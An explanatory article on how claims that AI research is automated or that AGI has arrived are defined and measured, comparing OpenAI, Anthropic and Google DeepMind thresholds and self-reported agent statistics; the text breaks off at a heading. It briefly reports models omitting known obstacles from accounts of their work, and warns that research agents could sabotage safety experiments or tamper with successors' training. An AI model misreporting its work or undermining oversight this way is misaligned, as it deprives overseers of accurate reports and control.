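# Claims that AI research has been automated or that AGI has been reached: how they are defined and checked

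## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use their current models to help make the next ones, and in September 2026 two of them published figures on how far this has gone. On 6 September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 17 September Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (AI R&D). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Claude "leads" when it does most of a task after a general request, with a human supervising. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch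 of the company's GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability.

In a headline the three look alike. Evidence that would support one of them, however, may have little bearing on the others.

### Four kinds of statement

The intern and the 26% are measured milestones, for which a company picks a definition, gathers data and reports how its systems score. Both are also self-reported. Anthropic took its scale from the research institute Epoch AI, whose *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed rating research tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. But Anthropic did the measuring itself, from internal records such as Slack messages. Its stated purpose, in *Measurements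 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is to let the public see into companies that are otherwise closed to it. Outsiders can check such figures, within limits. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic closely for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

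A safety threshold is a level of ability that a company sets in advance in a safety policy, with a commitment to stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its policy, the Preparedness Framework. Roughly, a model at that level may be able to discover and use unknown flaws in well-defended systems without a person guiding each step (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). A company can act on a threshold before it is sure that a model has reached it. OpenAI tightened security around Astra on 7 August because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical abilities, so the decision was based on caution as much as measurement. The decision also concerned only hacking, so it doesn't establish whether Astra can do AI research or is AGI.

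A formal declaration changes somebody's rights or duties. It requires a text, such as a contract, that gives the term legal force, and a person or body with the authority to apply it. Journalists at the Astra briefing asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, according to a report in *The New Stack* quoted by Spyglass.

Brockman offered an opinion. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Axios reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. The opinion of a company's president is evidence of what a well-informed and financially interested person believes, but he gave no criterion, so no test could show it to be wrong.

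Press reports call for the same caution, because they tend to state claims more strongly than their sources do. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) turned "not unreasonable to feel" into a plain assertion. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, changed Anthropic's "leads" to "driven by" and left the supervising human out of the opening sentence. Reports also differ on the starting point. Mint gives less than 1% in February, while the Reuters story in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives 1% in March.

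### One small project, from idea to result

AI R&D is the work of making better AI models. Epoch AI divides it into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks within them. OpenAI used the same six phases to classify what its agents do. To illustrate the phases, suppose a researcher notices that a model often makes mistakes when converting units, such as miles to kilometres, and suspects that its training data contain too few worked examples.

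Someone must first decide whether a problem deserves a week of work and a share of the computing cluster. OpenAI says that people there still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write.

The next step is the design. The researcher plans to train two small models that are identical except that one also sees 50,000 worked conversions. An agent might improve the plan by proposing a third model, trained on the same amount of unrelated text, to separate the effect of the conversions from the effect of having more data. That would raise the question of who gets credit for the idea, which OpenAI put to its staff. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that the researchers responsible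 for Astra's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

An agent can take over more hours of work in the building stage than in any other. It can generate the conversions, filter out the faulty ones, and write both the training code and a test. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 said that hypotheses are quick to form and implementation is slow, but considered both crucial. A mistake at this stage can also spoil everything after it. If the agent lets test questions get into the training data, the new model will score well because it has already seen them, and somebody has to think to check for that.

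Then the three models train. An agent can watch the runs overnight and restart one when a machine fails. According to OpenAI's follow-up report of November 2026, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the company's agents are much better at this than at launching runs.

In the morning the results show fewer conversion errors and a slight drop in reading comprehension. The agent can plot the scores and calculate whether the drop is larger than chance would produce. A person has to judge whether the experiment was sound and whether the reduction in errors is worth the drop in comprehension. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can hide mistakes that need substantial human correction, so this judgement can take real effort. The researcher or the agent then writes up the result, and a team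 leader decides whether to use the conversions in the next large model, where an error would have far more serious consequences than in the trial.

An agent may have done most of the work on this project, measured by time, while making almost none of the decisions. Any figure for "how much AI research is automated" therefore depends on whether it counts hours, tasks, words of output or ideas.

### Agents, and how people test them

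An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. If a training run crashes, a chatbot can suggest likely causes, while an agent can open the log, find that the machine ran out of memory, change a setting, restart the run and check that it doesn't crash again. An agent can also start other agents and give them parts of the task.

An intervention occurs when a human corrects or redirects the agent. For example, an agent might save memory by throwing away half the training data. The researcher notices and tells it to process the data in smaller batches, and the run then finishes properly. The task counts as a success, but the agent did not succeed alone. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention.

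Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one called CORE-Bench, in which a model receives a finished paper's code and data and has to repeat the analysis to see whether the same findings come out. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish a good model from a better one. Reproducing a paper is a precondition for original research but falls well short of it. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

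A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that controls what information it receives and retains and what actions it can take. One harness for CORE-Bench might give the model full error messages and ten attempts, while another gives it only the last line of each message and one attempt. The same model would probably score higher with the first. Readers need to know whether models being compared ran in the same harness, and whether ordinary users get the harness that produced a given score.

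METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only ten minutes. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, since it has to be more reliable. Anthropic's account of how its model Claude Mythos Preview did on METR's measure describes a model that could work for "at least" 16 hours, which is easy to misread because the hours are those a human professional would need.

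OpenAI uses human time differently. It groups the tasks its researchers give to agents by how long a person would need, then reports the success rate for each group, which was 46% for tasks of two to four hours in October. Although this is close to METR's 50% mark, it can't be read as a time horizon in METR's sense, because METR chooses its tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. Epoch AI also criticizes METR's measure, on the grounds that adjusting a small model on a well-specified task is very different from coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success, and much research is more like the latter.

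### Why automated research and AGI are separate claims

A system could do a great deal of machine-learning work without having general ability. Much of that work is done on a computer and produces a score, which suits an agent well, but the same system might be useless at calming an angry customer or teaching a class of ten-year-olds. Conversely, an AI with the range and competence of an ordinary educated adult could keep accounts, answer letters and plan a house move and still, like most educated adults, be unable to contribute to frontier AI research.

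OpenAI's two September statements also draw on different evidence. Brockman tied the "AGI era" to Astra's ability to operate ordinary software, and the company's examples included formatting a legal contract, laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return. *Research acceleration* covers how much OpenAI's own researchers use agents and how often those agents succeed. It was published three days after Brockman's remark and does not claim that AGI has arrived.

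People nevertheless connect the two through recursive self-improvement (RSI). OpenAI defines RSI as AI speeding up the development of future AI systems, while Ghaffary describes it as an AI system improving itself with little or no human help. A coding assistant that saves researchers a few hours a week could meet OpenAI's definition but not Ghaffary's. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely, a phrase that suggests RSI is a matter of degree, so a reader needs to check what degree a writer means.

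The argument that RSI leads to AGI starts with AI taking over part of AI research. Better models then arrive sooner and take over more of the research, which speeds up the next models further. If nothing slows this loop, ability rises very fast (an "intelligence explosion"), and AI gains general ability even though nobody built it directly. Epoch AI adds that such an explosion could begin well before full automation, because partial automation may already help substantially.

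The main question is whether anything slows the loop, and OpenAI names two things that could. The tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing power may run short as other obstacles are removed. If either constraint is tight, an agent that does ten times as much coding may make the next model arrive only slightly sooner.

Some observers think RSI has begun to take the place of AGI in the companies' announcements. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote on his blog, the day OpenAI published its post, "I think it's their new AGI" (Willison, 2026).

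### What can depend on the claims

Some safeguards already depend on claims of this sort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that companies will have to decide whether and how to add protections when their systems cross thresholds for automating research. It also warns that AI systems that do the research could sabotage safety experiments or tamper with the training of their successors without anyone noticing. OpenAI's restriction of its Astra model in August gives some idea of the practical effect. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the difference, so the restriction mostly moved the work elsewhere.

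Contracts can attach specific consequences to a loosely defined term like AGI. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its long-standing partner and investor, made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under such a clause, a formal declaration that AGI has been reached has very different consequences from a casual remark.

Expectations about research also affect investment. If agents can replace part of a research team's labour, a company has reason to spend more on computing, and its backers have reason to fund it. In separate hypothetical questions, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power or staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of computing power and 40% of staff.

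Regulation so far attaches few consequences to either term. According to The Next Web, the American review that Astra went through is voluntary and expressly gives no power to clear a model in advance, while the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to track and publish indicators of RSI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules the same weekend as the intern announcement. President Donald Trump has rejected the idea of new rules. Any legislature that took up OpenAI's proposal would have to define RSI, and under the company's own broad definition, every developer whose staff work faster with coding agents would already have something to report.

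## How automated AI research is defined

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and at least one group of forecasters have defined automated AI research, but their definitions differ. Some are based on the tasks a system can finish. Others are based on how the system compares with the people whose work it might do, or on how much faster AI models are improving. A system can meet a definition based on tasks and still fall far short of one based on progress.

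The purpose of a definition affects its wording. OpenAI's intern is a goal, and the company loses nothing by reaching it, whereas reaching a threshold in a safety policy restricts what a company can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), if a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement, the company must halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

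### Definitions that count tasks

OpenAI first described its target by comparison with a person. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. Neither phrase specifies a test. When OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal, it instead described the intern as doing "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

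To show that a system meets this definition, OpenAI needs examples of such tasks that its agents have finished. The definition doesn't set a required success rate. It doesn't set a required share of long tasks either, so a handful would satisfy the word "including".

"Well-defined" is even more open to interpretation. A researcher might ask an agent to find out why a model is bad at converting units, or to train two named models on two named files and report the difference in errors. Both jobs could take a person two days, but in the second case the researcher has already done most of the thinking. "Under human direction" is just as open to interpretation, because it covers both a single instruction at the start of the week and a correction every hour.

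Some people at OpenAI have used the word "intern" in a stronger sense than the September definition, which does not claim that the system replaces a person. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, said earlier in 2026 that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the system more modestly as a "parallel execution layer" around human researchers.

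OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki separates the intern from the automated AI researcher largely by how long each can work with little help. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported in March that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. The automated researcher, planned for 2028, would consist of many agents working on problems too large or complex for people. Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center" that could work coherently and indefinitely while people set its goals. He did not expect it to match people in every respect by 2028, and didn't think it had to.

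Duration is a sensible thing to measure because errors accumulate, as Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI told Heaven. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). But OpenAI's two targets measure duration differently, so a system could do very well on one and badly on the other. The intern's "few days" are days of human work, while Pachocki's "indefinitely" refers to how long the machines keep running.

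The wording also seems to have loosened. In March, Heaven wrote of an "autonomous AI research intern", but OpenAI's September definition omits "autonomous" and includes "under human direction". If both phrasings reflect the company's own target, the later one is easier to reach.

OpenAI's automated AI researcher would work "under human supervision", rather than "direction", to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Someone who directs a task decides what it is, while a supervisor may only check how it's going. Fortune (2026) adds that the researcher could set its own research questions, which would be a large step up from the intern. An observer could look for a line of work that an agent proposed, that people approved, and that proved worth the computing power. In September OpenAI gave no task length or success rate for this second goal.

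### Definitions that compare AI with people

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines AI self-improvement as the ability of a system to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. It sets two levels for this ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model could therefore reach High by serving as additional staff, without replacing anyone. At High, OpenAI must apply stricter security controls but may continue developing the model, which is a milder consequence than at Critical.

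A direct test of High would give some research teams an extra engineer and others the model, and then compare what the teams achieved. OpenAI has published the result of something much simpler, an internal survey. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a human mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. This comparison is close to the wording of High, but the survey measured preference, and the threshold concerns impact. A researcher may prefer an agent because it is available at any hour and never needs managing, even if a good engineer would have moved the project further. Because the threshold uses the phrase "equivalent to", somebody also has to decide how to compare a model's help with an engineer's.

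OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the text may soon change, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The old levels were still in use on 17 November, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a chapter on evaluations for High self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra meets that level.

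OpenAI uses "Critical" to mean "fully automated AI R&D" and gives two signs of it, either of which is enough. One is a speed-up, covered below with the measures of progress. The other is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator because it should appear before the speed-up. OpenAI doesn't specify what the agent must be superhuman at, and AI systems already outperform people at some narrow parts of research. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that if OpenAI means something different in kind from this, it should give readers a criterion. The essay also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. Without a criterion or an outside evaluator, OpenAI alone decides what counts as superhuman.

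Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) also compares models with people, but sets a much higher standard than matching a research assistant. It also gives two ways for a model to reach its AI R&D threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work for up to $5 billion would meet this condition.

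Anthropic's test is hypothetical because it concerns what the company's models "would be able to" do, so applying it would not require dismissing anyone. The company would have to infer the answer from smaller tests. The parts of the job that are hardest to test, such as picking a project or noticing that a result is suspiciously good, are probably the last that AI will take over.

Anthropic set the threshold lower in the October 2024 edition, at fully automating the work of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher". In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and involved judgements "more subjective than we would like". In the July 2026 threshold, Anthropic no longer mentions entry-level work. A company can rule out the replacement of its whole research staff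 far more confidently than the replacement of one junior member, but it also gets a much later warning because the higher threshold takes longer to reach.

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines an automation level for machine-learning R&D. A model reaches this level if it can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost. "Any" is ambiguous. It could mean at least one team, in which case automating a small group with routine work could be enough, or it could mean every team, in which case the test is close to Anthropic's.

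The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides the job differently. In its December 2025 model of AI progress, an "automated coder" can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI, but people still choose the experiments. A later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", removes the need for those people too. An observer could in principle check for an automated coder by seeing whether a company's code still got written after its programmers had moved to other work. But programmers at AI companies also make research decisions as they write code, so it isn't obvious where coding stops.

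### Definitions that measure the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold can also be met by "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, regardless of who does the work, if the reasons probably relate to the automation of AI R&D. Anthropic would have to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with two baselines: the rate it would otherwise expect, and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

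Doubling the rate means that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. Anthropic illustrates this with "effective" scale, which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective scale is then multiplied by 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so the rate of progress has doubled when a single year multiplies effective scale by 81, rather than by 18. In general, if a normal year multiplies effective scale by G, a year at s times the normal speed multiplies it by G to the power s.

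The result depends heavily on the baseline. In its March 2025 edition, Anthropic estimated that growth averaged about 35 times a year between early 2018 and early 2024. By that estimate, doubling the rate would fit two years of growth into one, or roughly 1,000 times a year.

In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic wrote of compressing two years of progress into one, and some readers wondered whether it meant doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, from April 2026, that it did not. Doubling productivity can be very different from doubling progress, because a researcher who runs twice as many experiments may not learn twice as much from them.

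The doubling must also plausibly be due in substantial part to automation, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. So Anthropic needs a measure of capabilities that is comparable across several generations of models, plus an estimate of how fast capabilities would have improved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. "Expect", "plausible" and "substantially" all call for judgement, so whether a model close to the threshold meets it depends on that judgement. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI R&D inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi cites this estimate to dispute Anthropic's finding that a new model does not meet the threshold, although the estimate was for a different internal model.

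OpenAI's speed test for Critical is far more demanding. A model meets it by causing a generational improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The company must also be able to sustain this pace for several months. Although the numbers are clear, the meaning of "generational" is vague because companies choose when to give a model a new name. A developer that released smaller improvements more often would seem to produce generations faster.

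The September 2025 edition gives no number for Google DeepMind's acceleration level. The level applies when developers have used a model to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rates. The wording "has been used" means the level depends on what has already happened, whereas Anthropic can act on what it expects.

### One imaginary system under each definition

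Suppose a company's system completes 60% of the two-day research tasks that staff assign to it, with one human correction per completed task. Suppose also that careful measurement shows the company's models improving 1.3 times as fast as they would without the system.

| Definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research intern | Meets it, on a natural reading | Tasks of about the right length; no required success rate; human direction allowed |
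| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | Undecided | No evidence on whether the system can choose research questions |
| OpenAI: High | Undecided | No agreed value for the help of a mid-career engineer |
| OpenAI: Critical, superhuman agent | Fails | Does not finish 40% of two-day tasks and needs correcting on the rest |
| OpenAI: Critical, speed | Fails | A generation takes about 15 weeks; the test requires 4 |
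| Anthropic: replaces research staff | Fails | People still have to correct the work |
| Anthropic: doubled progress | Fails, with one possible exception | 1.3 times is well below 2 |
| Google DeepMind: automation | Fails | The system cannot do a team's work without people |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Undecided | "Substantially" has no number |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder | Fails | The company still needs its programmers |

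The system meets only the intern definition, and a sceptic could dispute even that. In ordinary speech, someone who "can" do a job succeeds more than three times in five, and two days is at the short end of "a few". But the correction doesn't disqualify the system by OpenAI's own standards, because the company declared its goal reached while its agents still often needed intervention on much shorter tasks.

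Whether the imaginary system meets the High threshold depends on how much giving each researcher a capable engineer would have sped up progress, which nobody knows. The system meets the threshold if the engineer would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.2, but falls short if the factor would have been 1.5. OpenAI also specified a comparison with 2024, when researchers already had some AI tools, so a comparison with no AI at all doesn't quite match.

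A 1.3-times speedup falls well short of both companies' figures. It would cut twenty weeks to a little over fifteen, compared with OpenAI's four. In Anthropic's example, a year at 1.3 times the normal rate multiplies effective scale by 9 to the power 1.3, or about 17, but the threshold requires 81.

The possible exception is when something else speeds up progress at the same time. For example, the company might also buy enough extra computing power to raise progress to 1.54 times the baseline without the system. Together the two would double the rate of progress (1.54 × 1.3 = 2.0), with AI responsible for roughly a third of the increase. Reasonable people at the company could disagree about whether a third is "substantially attributable" to automation.

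The company could therefore announce an automated research intern and report the next day that its AI R&D threshold remained unmet, and both statements would be accurate. Readers who see only the announcement are likely to overestimate the system, while those who see only the safety report may not learn that much of the staff's daily work has changed.

### Choosing between tasks and acceleration

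The best argument for a task-based definition is that it can give a warning while there is still time to act. A company can log what its agents attempt each week and count how often they succeed, without waiting for the next generation of models. OpenAI justifies its High level similarly, arguing that the safety research and security needed at the Critical level take so long to build that they should be well advanced by the time a model reaches High.

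OpenAI's speed test requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. At four weeks per generation, twelve weeks would bring three generations of models, or as much progress as sixty weeks brought in 2024. OpenAI would therefore already have built the models it was worried about by the time it had evidence of the acceleration.

Acceleration tracks the danger much more closely than task completion does. OpenAI's concern about the Critical threshold is that new capabilities and risks could emerge too quickly for its present oversight methods to catch them. A measure of tasks would rank an agent that completes thousands of well-defined tasks above a system that has a mediocre success rate on routine work but contributes a few excellent ideas, even if only the second system sped up the next model and so might create this problem.

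OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, rather than which tasks it can do or how fast research moves, and a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. Developers could compute it early and repeatedly, and could compare results across companies if they agreed on the text. But perplexity can't be used to tell who or what made a model better, so it couldn't replace a threshold for automated research.

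Task measures come early and acceleration measures come closer to the harm, so it makes sense to use both, with less demanding precautions tied to the first and more demanding ones to the second. OpenAI's two levels already work roughly like this. Anthropic noted in its July 2026 policy that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI R&D, with less demanding safeguards, but it did not set any in that edition.

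## What OpenAI and Anthropic measured about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic took their figures from their own staff's work records. OpenAI measured how long its coding agents ran and how often they succeeded, and asked researchers what the agents had contributed. Anthropic rated its AI R&D work by how much of it Claude did. Outsiders can't repeat either measurement without those records, but they can check whether the published results fit the claims.

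OpenAI published its results in two reports. The first, dated 6 September 2026, contains the intern announcement and covers January to mid-August. The second, dated 18 November, extends the figures to October, breaks them down by type of work and draws on interviews with researchers. Altman set the target in October 2025 with a deadline but no published test, so OpenAI could choose its evidence later.

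### How long the agents ran

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The company compared the total time its agents ran with the total time its people worked, counting eight hours of running time as one workday. Four agents running in parallel for two hours each therefore count as one agent-workday.

Eight hours times 3.1 is 24.8 hours, so the figure amounts to roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* explains that the measure adds up the time agents spend running in parallel, and that an agent doesn't necessarily produce in an hour what a researcher would. The figure therefore doesn't represent three additional researchers, although eWeek observed that it may sound that way.

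Running time can overstate or understate the work an agent does. An agent that pursues a hopeless approach for eight hours adds a full workday to the total, while one that finishes a two-day job in ten minutes adds about a fiftieth of a workday. Running time can also rise because researchers leave more agents on overnight. OpenAI has a similar reservation about the amount of code its teams generate. It describes this measure as relatively easy to gather but hard to interpret, because it is unclear how the amount of code relates to research progress.

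OpenAI changed the basis of the figure for October. Infobae gives it as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level in May. Calendar days include weekends, so the number isn't directly comparable with 3.1. If researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day, and growth since August was faster than the increase from 3.1 to 5.7.

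Individual use also varied widely around these averages. The median researcher used $600 worth of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $7,000 and then $23,000. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agent output for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. The typical employee hardly used agents in December, so any growth would produce a large multiple.

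OpenAI also found that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) points out that the company had both more agents and more computing power by then. OpenAI acknowledges this, and its data cannot separate the two causes.

The drop in OpenAI researchers' requests for technical help may be more convincing. Fewer researchers were posting in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for help, and one team had stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because attendance had dropped. OpenAI says that, as far as it knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. Researchers with a deadline have little reason to stop asking colleagues for help unless they are getting it elsewhere. This is good evidence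 that agents have taken over much of the technical support, but technical support is only a small part of what a research intern would do.

### How often the agents succeeded

OpenAI measured success with what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that went through past work sessions and sorted them into successes and failures. The company grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would have needed, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. For instance, if a researcher asked an agent to repair a crashed training run, a later record of the run finishing would show that the repair had worked.

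Leaving out the uncertain cases can distort the result. For example, if 40 of 100 sessions had a clear outcome and 18 of those were successes, the published rate would be 45%. If the agents succeeded in only 12 of the other 60, the true rate would be 30%. The unclear sessions could equally include more successes than failures, and OpenAI doesn't claim to know which is the case.

The classifier can also make mistakes, and these matter more when failures are common. Suppose agents succeed 35% of the time, and the classifier recognises 90% of the successes but mistakes 20% of the failures for successes. The measured success rate would then be 0.9 × 35% + 0.2 × 65%, or about 45%. If these error rates stayed the same every month, the measured improvement would be smaller than the true one, with a real gain of 10 percentage points appearing as 7.

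A greater danger is that the agents get better at making failed work look finished. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. A classifier that gave weight to such descriptions would record some failures as successes, and more often as newer models came into use. OpenAI could test for this by having researchers grade a random sample of the same sessions.

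In its November report, OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Even if each figure is several points off, the rise is large. It is also consistent with the September report, in which OpenAI said success rates were generally increasing between January and July.

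Part of the rise may have come from researchers giving the agents different work. Agents do far better at some types of work than others, as the figures below show. The second and fourth figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the November report.

| Type of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
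| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The overall success rate can rise without agents improving if researchers delegate more of the tasks that agents already do well. Suppose the success rate stays at 79% for monitoring tasks and 25% for the coding tasks in the last row. If monitoring makes up a fifth of what researchers delegate and those coding tasks make up the rest, the overall rate is about 36%. If monitoring grows to three-fifths, the overall rate rises to about 57%. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain some of the improvement it measured. Sorting tasks by length removes part of the problem, but an easy three-hour task still counts the same as a hard one.

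A change in the mix of tasks could also make the agents look worse than they are. OpenAI wrote in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If researchers gave the agents harder work as the agents improved, success rates would understate the improvement. To find out which effect was larger, OpenAI would need to test old and new models on the same set of tasks.

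Differences between types of work also complicate the activity figures. TechRadar reports success rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Yet code for research and infrastructure was by far the largest use of agents in September's data. OpenAI's researchers were therefore using agents most for work in which the agents probably failed more often than they succeeded. That can still be worthwhile, because a failed attempt takes little of a researcher's time if the failure is easy to spot. It takes much more time when the code seems to work and somebody has to find the mistake later.

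### Whether the intern can do tasks of "a few days"

OpenAI defines the intern as able to do tasks that take a "few days", which is at least two eight-hour days, but the success rates it offers in support are for tasks of eight hours or less. The text of the September report, which contains the announcement, gives no success rate for longer tasks. The main findings of the November report also stop at four to eight hours, as do the detailed accounts of it by Infobae and TechRadar.

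In October the agents completed 46% of tasks of about three hours and 35% of tasks of about six hours, using the midpoint of each group as its length. The odds of success fell by a little over a third when the length doubled. By a rough calculation, if they kept falling at that rate, agents would complete about 18% of three-day tasks on their own. The same calculation with March's figures gives less than 4%. OpenAI made its announcement between those two months.

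The 18% figure deserves little weight. Three-day tasks may be difficult for different reasons than six-hour ones, and researchers may delegate a long task only when they have some reason to think the agent will succeed. The calculation also leaves out tasks that agents complete with help, though the definition allows help because the intern works "under human direction".

OpenAI found in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If the November rates count only unassisted successes, and OpenAI used the same method both times, the 13% for March would correspond to an overall success rate of more than 26%, including assisted successes. An agent that a researcher corrects once or twice may well finish some tasks of several days. The September report doesn't describe how much correction such tasks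 needed, though, and a researcher who has to correct an agent every hour has delegated very little of the task.

So OpenAI's claim is plausible if it means that agents sometimes finish research tasks of a few days with a person's help. The published rates don't support the stronger claim that a researcher can hand over such a task and expect a sound result a few days later. Many people would expect that of a good human intern, and readers of the announcement could easily assume it of the agents.

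### Who had the ideas

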